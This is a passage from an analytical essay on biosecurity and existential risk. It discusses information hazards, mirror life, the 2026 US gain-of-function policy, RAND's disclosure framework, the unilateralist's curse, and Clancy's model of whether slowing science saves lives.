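Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome would have been a new weapon of terror, since past weapons programmes struggled to spread even very lethal toxins widely. They conclude that at least limited disclosure was probably better. Maxipok would have given almost no guidance, because a toxin that cannot spread from person to person is very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. Someone who followed only that rule would have had no reason to care whether patients got an antitoxin sooner. If they also assumed that secrecy is safer whenever experts mention weapons, they would have made the same mistake of withholding the research.

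### Warnings that give people the idea

A warning can also spread danger, even if it contains no scientific results. Lewis and colleagues give two examples.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. Some writers, citing a 2017 review of biological weapons programmes by W. Seth Carus, argue that Western powers' public rejection of these weapons led Japan to believe that those powers thought them useful, and inspired its own programme. Historians also report that Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who led the Japanese programme, argued that weapons worth banning must be effective. This is reasonable evidence that the ban helped Ishii make his case, but weaker evidence that Japan would otherwise have done nothing, since Ishii was ambitious, his country was preparing for war, and other states, including France, were already studying biological weapons.

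The evidence about al-Qaeda is more direct. Lewis and colleagues say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group to start a biological weapons programme, citing a 2002 *New Yorker* article by Lawrence Wright. A 1999 memo that journalists later found on a computer in Kabul supports their claim. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only after its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

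Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, give a different account, dating Zawahiri's anthrax programme to 2001 and tracing it to his study of Western biomedical publications. The two accounts are compatible, because Zawahiri may have got the idea from the warnings and the methods from the publications. However, the memo shows only what he believed, and he might have come across the idea some other way.

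Neither example shows that silence would have been better. Al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack, and officials would have found it hard to get money for defences against bioterrorism without mentioning it. If warnings doubled the number of groups that tried to make a weapon but halved each group's chance of success, the expected number of attacks would stay the same.

For people trying to reduce existential risk, the most frightening scenarios are the most useful for raising money and winning over governments, but they are also the most likely to interest someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Describing the danger in general terms and giving the details only to people who can act on them would reduce this risk, but it would also make the warning harder for outsiders to check.

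### Mirror life

Scientists faced this choice over mirror life, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and urged researchers not to try.

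A public warning about mirror organisms made more sense than one about a nearly finished weapon would have, because attackers lacked many of the necessary pieces and so got little immediate help from it. The people most likely to build a mirror organism were well-meaning scientists, including some who signed the warning, and they needed to know about the danger to avoid it. The warning's risks could outweigh its benefits if the missing techniques become cheap, because everyone will already know from it what to aim for.

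In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, called this excellent and said it matched what many of the scientists behind the warning wanted (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). But a funding rule doesn't bind private companies or foreign laboratories. A *Science* news story, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) republished in translation, reports that no government had yet banned the research by law and that some scientists considered a ban premature.

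Maxipok strongly supports a ban on making living mirror cells. Few other biological projects could plausibly threaten nearly all complex life, and stopping this one early would sacrifice little, because chemists can study mirror molecules for use in medicines without making a living cell. Someone who cared only about people now alive would probably agree, so the case for a ban does not depend on a large value of V.

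### Restrictions on gain-of-function research

The July 2026 policy also restricts gain-of-function research on existing microbes, a much larger field where restrictions have greater downsides. After the H5N1 dispute, the United States paused funding in 2014 for some such experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and later adopted rules for reviewing proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was in place. Yudkowsky and Soares had complained that the pandemic led to no such controls. The 2026 policy partly addresses their complaint, at least for research the American government funds.

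The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or reviving an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard. The government will not fund work that meets both conditions. If a project only might meet them, a new independent board must review it, normally within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

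The policy does allow work on vaccines, drugs and other defences. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to such defences against its possible harm, but the policy includes no method for doing so. Earlier policies relied on lists of particular microbes, whereas this one applies to anything that could harm people, animals or plants. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, says officials could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the paper on information hazards with Lewis, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

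There is already some evidence of lost defensive work. According to the *Science* story, 40 projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now, and about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects study antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses.

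Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If one of the suspended projects would have led to a treatment that cut those deaths by 1%, every month of delay would eventually lead to about 1,000 more deaths. Most projects don't lead to such a treatment, so the expected loss from suspending any one of them is much smaller. But if suspending them doesn't change the chance of an existential catastrophe, even a strict follower of maxipok has no reason to accept that loss.

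The American Society for Microbiology argued that stopping some of the research the policy covers would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

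*Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) challenges such critics to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. The mousepox paper is a partial answer, since some experts credit it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, but nobody planned that benefit, which came from the alarm the paper caused. The challenge is a good one to put to supporters of experiments like Fouchier's, but it doesn't justify suspending antibody studies, which don't make any microbe more dangerous.

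Wain-Hobson himself says it would be a dereliction of duty to abandon research on natural viruses. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that it does not spread easily between people. Yet SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that when the NIH restarted its network for studying emerging diseases in October 2026, it banned the network from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this conflicted with the network's mission. The ban has some justification, because a catalogue of dangerous wild viruses might help an attacker and collecting samples can infect the collectors. But it also makes doctors less likely to recognise the next such virus when it reaches people.

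The effects should become clearer as agencies apply the policy, which gave them until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. In a September 2026 working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the research organisation RAND urged the agencies to adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. Clear criteria would help the tuberculosis researchers most, because they can't easily tell whether their work is allowed. Clancy's model addresses the larger question of whether slowing biology as a whole would prevent more deaths than it causes.

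### RAND's procedure for deciding what to disclose

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND wrote their 2025 framework to help one of RAND's research centres decide what to publish.

1. Before a project begins, its leader fills in a form about any hazardous information it might produce, who might misuse it, and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. This usually takes less than half an hour.
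2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than halfway through, the team answers 16 more detailed questions. It scores both the likelihood of misuse and the possible consequences from 1 to 5.
3. The two scores give a position on a five-by-five grid, which points to one of four outcomes: publish normally, publish without the hazardous details, share the results only with people who need them, or don't do the research.
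4. The team repeats the assessment at the end, in case the project has produced something unexpected.

The framework's main advantage is that it starts early. The H5N1 dispute began after researchers had finished the experiments and presented them at a conference, when it was too late to choose a safer experiment and hard to keep the result secret. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding early for the same reason.

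The grid is least reliable for the events that matter most to existential risk. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that it can give the same likelihood score to a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For a disaster that would kill a billion people, those chances correspond to 100,000 and ten million expected deaths, but both could be rated an intermediate risk. They sensibly advise calculating the expected harm directly in such cases, though the calculation then depends on estimates of very small probabilities, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed are easy to get wrong by a large factor.

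The framework could also have led to the wrong decision on botulinum toxin H. Its standard advice for a moderate risk is to publish without the hazardous details, which is what the discoverers did. The question about lost benefits might have prompted them to send the sequence to antitoxin researchers straight away, but only if they had given it as much weight as the risk scores. Checking the claim that no antitoxin worked would have helped more than any score.

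In difficult cases, RAND's managers can consult a review board of internal and external experts, but the managers make the final decision. That may be reasonable for a policy institute with little to gain from publishing a dangerous result, but a laboratory racing a rival to a discovery has a much stronger interest in publishing.

### Who should decide

Many scientists have said that the uses of their discoveries are not their concern. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project, said that when something is "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism. It holds that a person may decide whether to create or spread knowledge without morally assessing how others are likely to use it.

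Douglas says most people think a chemical company should consider whether its customers will make illegal drugs with its products, even if it doesn't intend them to. People can also use knowledge well or badly, so the isolationist has to explain why it is different. One possible reason is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. But that value would have to outweigh everything else, in which case governments should also cut spending on hospitals and schools to pay for more science. Another possible reason is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. Douglas replies that predictions needn't be precise to be useful. Misuse is more likely, for example, if there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and a group is known to want one.

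The best argument for isolationism is that society can divide up moral work. Defence lawyers argue for their own clients and rely on the court system to produce just verdicts. In the same way, scientists could pursue knowledge and leave regulators to judge its dangers, which would avoid duplicated effort and give the task to people with the right expertise. Douglas objects that this works only if regulators do their part, and when he wrote in 2014 most ethics committees and funders did not consider misuse. He adds that even with good regulators, asking scientists to do a quick check when the danger is clear and severe would take them very little effort and might prevent a disaster. Since true dual-use problems arise only when the danger is clear and severe, isolationism fails in the cases where scientists most want to rely on it.

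The 2026 American policy comes close to this division of work. Scientists make the first assessment, their institutions check it, and an independent board reviews the difficult cases. But the policy mainly governs which experiments receive funding. It only suggests that journals consider stricter review of hazardous papers, so an editor can still publish a dangerous result from a privately funded laboratory.

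Evans and colleagues doubt that scientists and editors should make the final decision about publication. Scientists and editors rarely see secret intelligence about who wants biological weapons, and publication advances their careers or earns them money. In 2005 the American biosecurity board voted unanimously in favour of publishing a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against. Evans and colleagues therefore think government censorship is sometimes justified, for instance if a laboratory found an easy way to make something as deadly and contagious as smallpox.

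They also warn that authoritarian governments routinely justify censorship by exaggerating the danger of what they suppress, so officials should not be able to act solely on a cost-benefit calculation and without oversight. Bostrom's figure for future lives makes this warning more urgent. If V is 10^16, a one-in-a-billion chance that a paper leads to human extinction is an expected loss of ten million lives, and an official could claim a chance that small for almost any virology paper. The paper's author could claim that suppressing it is just as dangerous, because suppression might delay a vaccine. Neither could prove the other wrong, so a rule that gave decisive weight to such claims would in practice favour whoever had the power to decide.

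Douglas argues that withholding a result can be useful even if scientists expect someone else to publish it soon, citing the year-long pause on H5N1 experiments, which delayed the field by up to a year. A delay of that length can be enough to write new rules or prepare a defence. The pause was voluntary, however, and lasted only because none of the scientists who had agreed to it resumed work early.

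## When any one of many people can act alone

A single laboratory could have ended the year-long pause on H5N1 experiments by going back to work, even if every other laboratory thought that was a mistake. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that nobody can undo, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, HIV researchers accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most think the finding is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

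Nobody has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. Suppose a step would do more harm than good, and each of n people has a probability p of wrongly favouring it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance is 23% for five people and 64% for twenty. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

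In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller model, each person's estimate is the step's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of one, each person has a 16% chance of favouring the step. With four people, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%. Errors don't cause the same problem for beneficial steps, because only one person has to see the benefit for the step to be taken.

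The formula overstates the danger when people's errors are related. If twenty scientists all rely on the same risk assessment, they will mostly act or hold back together, and the chance that someone acts wrongly is closer to 5% than to 64%.

### Why overriding stakes make it worse

Suppose a protective measure would cause an expected 100,000 near-term deaths and have no effect on existential risk. Nobody knows it would have no effect, and each person's estimate of the effect has a random error with a standard deviation of one in a million. Each person acts if their estimate of the reduction in risk, multiplied by V, exceeds 100,000 lives.

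| V | Estimated cut needed to act | One person acts | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 (everyone now alive) | 12.5 in a million | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 5 × 10^10 (a constant 20% risk per century) | 2 in a million | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 10^11 | 1 in a million | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's figure) | 1 in 100 billion | 50% | 97% | over 99.99% |

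With V at 10^16, the 100,000 deaths barely affect the decision, which depends on whether a person's error is positive or negative. Someone who estimates that the measure cuts existential risk by one in a million expects it to save ten billion lives, while someone who estimates that it raises the risk by the same amount expects it to lose ten billion. Their estimates differ by only two in a million, but each will think the other is about to make a terrible mistake.

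Shrinking the estimates, which is the remedy for the optimizer's curse, would hardly help. A positive estimate is still positive when halved, and because V is so large, it still outweighs the deaths.

If the measure had no near-term cost, the size of V wouldn't change who favoured it. But a large V could still make supporters less willing to defer to people who disagree, since waiting for agreement would seem to put billions of lives at risk.

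Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar effect in a model of two rivals racing to build AGI. A catastrophe would cost both of them D, whoever caused it. If one rival thinks its AI has a probability π_self of being safe and the other's has a lower probability, π_rival, it sees an extra benefit in deploying first, equal to

D × (π_self − π_rival).

A developer that believes its own AI is safer than its rivals' will want to deploy it sooner if it fears a greater catastrophe. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the AI race partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

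Tan presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Here, the value depends on which developer acts. If one developer really is much safer and the other is certain to deploy, it may be right for the safer one to go first, but there is a danger that both will believe they are the safer one.

### Publishing, leaking and acting for the world

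In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism. Four governments are thought to have known it already, and all had kept it secret. The staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb, but thought challenging nuclear secrecy was more important. Bostrom and colleagues consider it too soon to say whether they were wrong.

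Biologists face the same problem. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a hazardous result. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether the paper on making horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist in a hundred pursuing work that the rest would have left alone. If each of a hundred scientists had a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

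Leaks weaken the case for sharing a dangerous result only with trusted laboratories. In the earlier comparison, which assumed no leaks, expected deaths from a small, poorly trained group of attackers were four if the discoverers shared the result, five if they told nobody, and 70 if they published it. If twenty laboratories receive the result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should know, expected deaths from sharing rise to about 46. Sharing is better than withholding only if the total chance of a leak is below 1.5%, or about one in 1,300 for each laboratory.

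A state can also take a drastic step on the world's behalf. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the last one does it and lowers the average temperature by almost 1°C. Pre-emptive force carries the same risk. If ten states could each bomb a suspicious data centre, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 40%.

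Sources disagree about how many actors could geoengineer the climate alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, supposed that most cities could afford to do so, but the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage while regulation lags. Pursuing it this way would be dangerous even if everyone judged its effects correctly.

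Fear of a rival can also lead a cautious person to act. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on one. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, though a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls probably did more. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

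### When any one person can block a step

If a step needs everyone's consent, the person with the most pessimistic judgement decides whether it happens. MacAskill (2022) calls this the bureaucrat's curse in *EA and the current funding situation*. Bostrom and colleagues treat it as the same problem in reverse, and the same formula applies. If each of five reviewers can veto a useful vaccine project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, they will block 23% of such projects. Twenty reviewers would block 64%.

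A large V has the same effect on vetoes. Suppose the vaccine project would save 100,000 expected lives and make no difference to existential risk. About half of the reviewers who used Bostrom's figure would estimate that it raised the risk slightly, and would feel obliged to stop it.

The best-known veto is in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. National interest explains many of these vetoes, but members often appeal to the common good. In 2011 the United States defended its veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would impede peace talks.

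*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a forum post, applies the point to censorship. A reviewer who suppresses a text that all the other reviewers think is fine is acting unilaterally, just like a writer who publishes against everyone else's advice. One reader replied that the reviewers could vote. If it took three of the five reviewers in the vaccine example to stop a project, they would wrongly block about one in 900 instead of nearly one in four.

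A veto may also stop only the people who respect it. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that university-led experiments planned in Britain and Sweden never went ahead, after opposition from community groups and others. But Make Sunsets, a Californian company that sells "cooling credits", began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022. It has released 213, too few to affect the climate measurably, and Mexico responded with a ban over its own territory.

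### Remedies and what they require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's expected bias. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it.

People can deliberate by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. To do this, they need to know who the others are and be able to talk to them easily. Deliberation doesn't work well if sharing the evidence is itself dangerous, as with a method for making a virus deadlier. People may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

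People can treat their own willingness to act as evidence of error. Someone who wants to act when nobody else does should ask how good the step is likely to be, given that theirs is the most favourable estimate. Someone who wants to block a step when nobody else does should make the opposite correction. Unlike simple shrinking, this can turn a slightly positive estimate negative. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. People don't need to communicate to do this, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are, and they have to expect the others to make the same correction. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision.

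People can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but letting a group rule decide what they do. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though people are unlikely to adopt it. More realistic rules are to follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if one thinks a majority would agree.

The table compares these options for five people whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The true value is −1 for the harmful step and +1 for the beneficial step.

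| Rule | Chance the harmful step goes ahead | Chance the beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who favours it may act | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1 may act | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone pools their estimates and uses the average | 1% | 99% |

All the remedies prevent some beneficial steps, but voting and pooling prevent very few. Both depend on everyone accepting the result. A national law may only move the problem to the international level, where the most permissive country decides. If four countries agree to vote on cooling the planet but a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, the vote can't stop that country.

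American microbiologists showed in 1974 that a group can create its own rule. They agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. This is encouraging, but they had to hold back for only a matter of months, and most of them wanted the research to resume.

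### Armstrong's response

Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their ideas, but the economy benefits from letting them try. Countries negotiate over pollution at length, sharing information and comparing estimates, until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result.

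He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He worries about gain-of-function research because scientists defended it with internal reviews and general appeals to the value of knowledge, which work well enough for ordinary projects but were never meant for research that could cause a pandemic. He says future AI belongs in all three categories.

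This limit on the principle is sensible, and it leaves existential risk as the area where people most need the principle. However, the negotiations that Armstrong praises give powerful countries something close to a veto. That may prevent one country from cooling the planet rashly, but it can also block a useful agreement for years.

### When conformity does harm

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, another forum post, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler,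 Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas.

These examples are weaker evidence about existential risk than they look. The Nazis whom Schindler deceived and the slaveholders whom Tubman defied were not well-meaning colleagues with a different estimate of the common good. Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if he had been wrong. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. His case supports letting people block a nuclear launch, but not letting them order one. People may also remember successful dissenters better than failed ones, such as Thomas Austin, the landowner who started a plague of rabbits in Australia by releasing a few in 1859.

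Bostrom and colleagues offer two other explanations for the good record of acting alone. The first is luck. Many dissenters were in effect making the same bet, that science and innovation would turn out well, so their successes aren't independent evidence. The second is that people used to defer far too much to authority, and the curse partly corrected this. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if excessive deference is still common, the principle could make things worse.

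A variation on the table shows the effect of a shared bias. Suppose all five people tend to underestimate new ideas by 1.5, perhaps because they trained in the same tradition. Each has only a 31% chance of favouring the beneficial step. If anyone may act, somebody takes the step 84% of the time, but a majority vote approves it only 17% of the time. Voting cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. A reader of the second forum post therefore suggested that people should think unilaterally but act multilaterally, because a group that discourages disagreement loses the independent judgements that make its votes useful.

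Conformity is also harmful when the group's interests conflict with the public's. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses, whose cartel is stronger if none of them breaks away. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on whether to leak them among officials with access, some of whom had helped make the policies the papers exposed.

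One answer is to consider the views of the people a decision affects as well as those able to make it. The people affected can't vote on a secret without learning it, but the person who holds it can consider how they would vote if they knew. Many Americans would probably have wanted Ellsberg to publish, but few people would want a scientist to publish instructions for making a deadlier virus.

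## Whether slowing science would save more lives than it costs

A ban on building mirror cells would barely slow medical research. Slowing biology as a whole would delay treatments as well as weapons, so it could easily kill more people than it saved. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) is the fullest attempt so far to compare the two effects. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions work better. The grants help people become richer and live longer, but they also bring forward the day when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

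### What a year of science is worth

Clancy compares a world in which science continues with one in which it stops for a year. He uses the difference to estimate the value of a year of science, and he assumes that speeding science up by a year would be worth about the same. His model has five main assumptions.

1. A year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25%, permanently.
2. Science accounts for about 56% of the rise in life expectancy, so a year without it would leave later survival rates about seven months behind.
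3. A discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries, and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide.
4. From about 2038, new biological techniques raise everyone's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic by m. Stopping science for a year postpones this danger by a year. Pandemics cross borders within weeks, so the harm arrives much sooner than the benefits.
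5. Each year there is a 2% chance that something, such as advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer help anyone predict the effects of science. Clancy leaves out whatever happens after that.

He illustrates the trade-off with a parent who can postpone the danger by one year. Otherwise it will begin when their child is born. An extra year of danger costs the child a fraction m of a lifetime's welfare, and it costs the grandchild the same, because a child who dies young has no children. The benefits arrive in time only for the grandchild. Higher income adds 0.125% to the grandchild's lifetime welfare, and a longer life adds 0.261%. The parent should let science continue if

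2m < 0.125% + 0.261%,

which means that m must be below about 0.2%.

In the full model, the break-even value of m is between 0.13% and 0.15%, depending on how Clancy represents improvements in health. COVID-19 raised the average person's chance of dying in 2021 by roughly 0.1%. Engineered pandemics would therefore have to kill more people in an average year than COVID-19 did in 2021 for a pause to do more good than harm.

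Clancy takes his estimates of m from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The table shows how much good the average dollar spent on science does, as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | No new danger | Superforecasters | Experts | Break-even |
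|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added deaths per year (m) | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 0.1315% |
| Loss from earlier pandemics | 0 | −1 | −18 | −61 |
| Gain from higher income | 39 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
| Gain from better health | 25 | 25 | 23 | 20 |
| Gain from the two combined | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 69 | 68 | 48 | 0 |

Clancy puts the return at about 70 times the value of the gift, though he later settles on 60. The experts expect almost 20 times as many added deaths as the superforecasters, but even on the experts' figures, pausing science does more harm than good. The health gains alone outweigh the losses from pandemics, so the result doesn't depend on weighing deaths against money.

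The case against a pause depends on counting people who aren't born yet. Few people now alive will still be here in 74 years, when the average benefit arrives, but most will be alive when the danger begins in 2038. In a population of eight billion, a one-year delay would prevent about 170,000 expected deaths on the superforecasters' figures and three million on the experts'. On this timetable, someone who cares only about existing people should favour the pause. The timetable overstates the case for pausing, because rich countries benefit much sooner and real discoveries bring benefits gradually. Still, caution is better for people alive today, even though the next few generations would gain more from speed.

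The result also depends heavily on the assumed 2% yearly chance of a transformed world, which implies a 74% chance that past trends still hold when the danger begins and a 22% chance that they hold when the benefits arrive. If the yearly chance were 5%, these figures would fall to 46% and 2%, and science would lose most of its expected benefit. On a rough recalculation, the break-even value of m would then be about 0.015%, below the experts' estimate but still above the superforecasters'. Clancy based the 2% partly on judgements that human-level AI had a 10% to 45% chance of arriving by 2043. After the AI progress of the past two years, 5% seems at least as reasonable.

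Pausing science would achieve nothing if biologists have already published what an attacker needs and the attacker lacks only better AI. Clancy finds that science is then worth continuing however large m is. His results also have little bearing on pausing AI development, which he leaves out because companies drive it more than academic science does.

### If a pandemic could end civilisation

These results assume that civilisation survives every pandemic. When Clancy drops that assumption, the answer depends on how much the future is worth and on whose forecasts are right. The experts' forecasts imply that engineered pandemics would carry a one in 4,375 chance of extinction each year. The superforecasters' forecasts imply one in 625,000, about 140 times lower.

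On the experts' figures, the ordinary benefits of a year of science are worth about as much as eight extra days of life for everyone on Earth. Bringing the danger forward by a year risks the whole future with a probability of one in 4,375. The eight days are worth that risk only if the future is worth less than

8 × 4,375 = 35,000 days,

or about 95 years, of the present world's welfare. The last column of the table converts this threshold into lives of a hundred years each, so that it can be set beside V, the value of the future.

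| Forecasts | Benefit of a year of science | A pause is better if the future is worth more than | In lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 days for everyone | 95 years of present welfare | 8 billion |
| Superforecasters | 11 days for everyone | 19,000 years of present welfare | 1.5 trillion |

Bostrom's 10^16 lives is above both thresholds, so anyone who accepts that figure, and this model, should want the pause. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, V is about 50 billion lives, which favours a pause on the experts' forecasts but not on the superforecasters'. (Clancy's simpler model of health gives higher thresholds, of about 470 and 91,000 years.)

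The experts' threshold is low enough that people can reach it without being longtermists. American guidance on cost-benefit analysis from 2023 recommended discounting the most distant benefits at 1.1% a year. At that rate, and with incomes growing by 1% a year, a future like the present would be worth about 130 years of present welfare, which is enough to favour a pause. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether the figure of one in 4,375 is believable.

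### The tournament and its record

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, debated them in mixed groups, and finally saw the forecasts and reasoning of other groups. They could revise their answers at each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

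Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The median superforecaster's final estimate was a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median expert's was about 10%.

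Clancy calls these forecasts the gold standard, but the figures for extinction have a weaker basis than the rest. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers asked about extinction from engineered pathogens in a separate survey, outside the main tournament, because they worried about information hazards. The numbers that decide Clancy's result therefore didn't go through the full process of debate and revision. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. Clancy also had to convert their answers into yearly risks, using assumptions such as an average death toll of 20% for any pandemic that kills between 10% and 99.9% of humanity.

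He trusts the superforecasters more, for three reasons:

- Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%.
- People who worried most about AI also gave higher chances to unrelated natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts (0.14% by 2100, compared with 0.01% among those who worried least). This suggests a general pessimism, which might also draw people into studying catastrophes.
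- In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks by the groups they considered between 2013 and 2022. There was apparently one.

The record of attacks is very weak evidence, because even if the true expected number was 2.75, the chance of seeing one attack or none was about one in four. The pattern in people's worries is more persuasive, but someone who overestimates the risk from asteroids may still be right about the risk from viruses.

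Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the first 38 of 172 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change, though the median forecast was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give little reason to prefer either side's view of extinction.

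Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. AI could raise pandemic risk by giving untrained people some of the skills they have so far lacked to make biological weapons. If the superforecasters assumed slow AI progress when they estimated pandemic risk, their estimates are probably too low.

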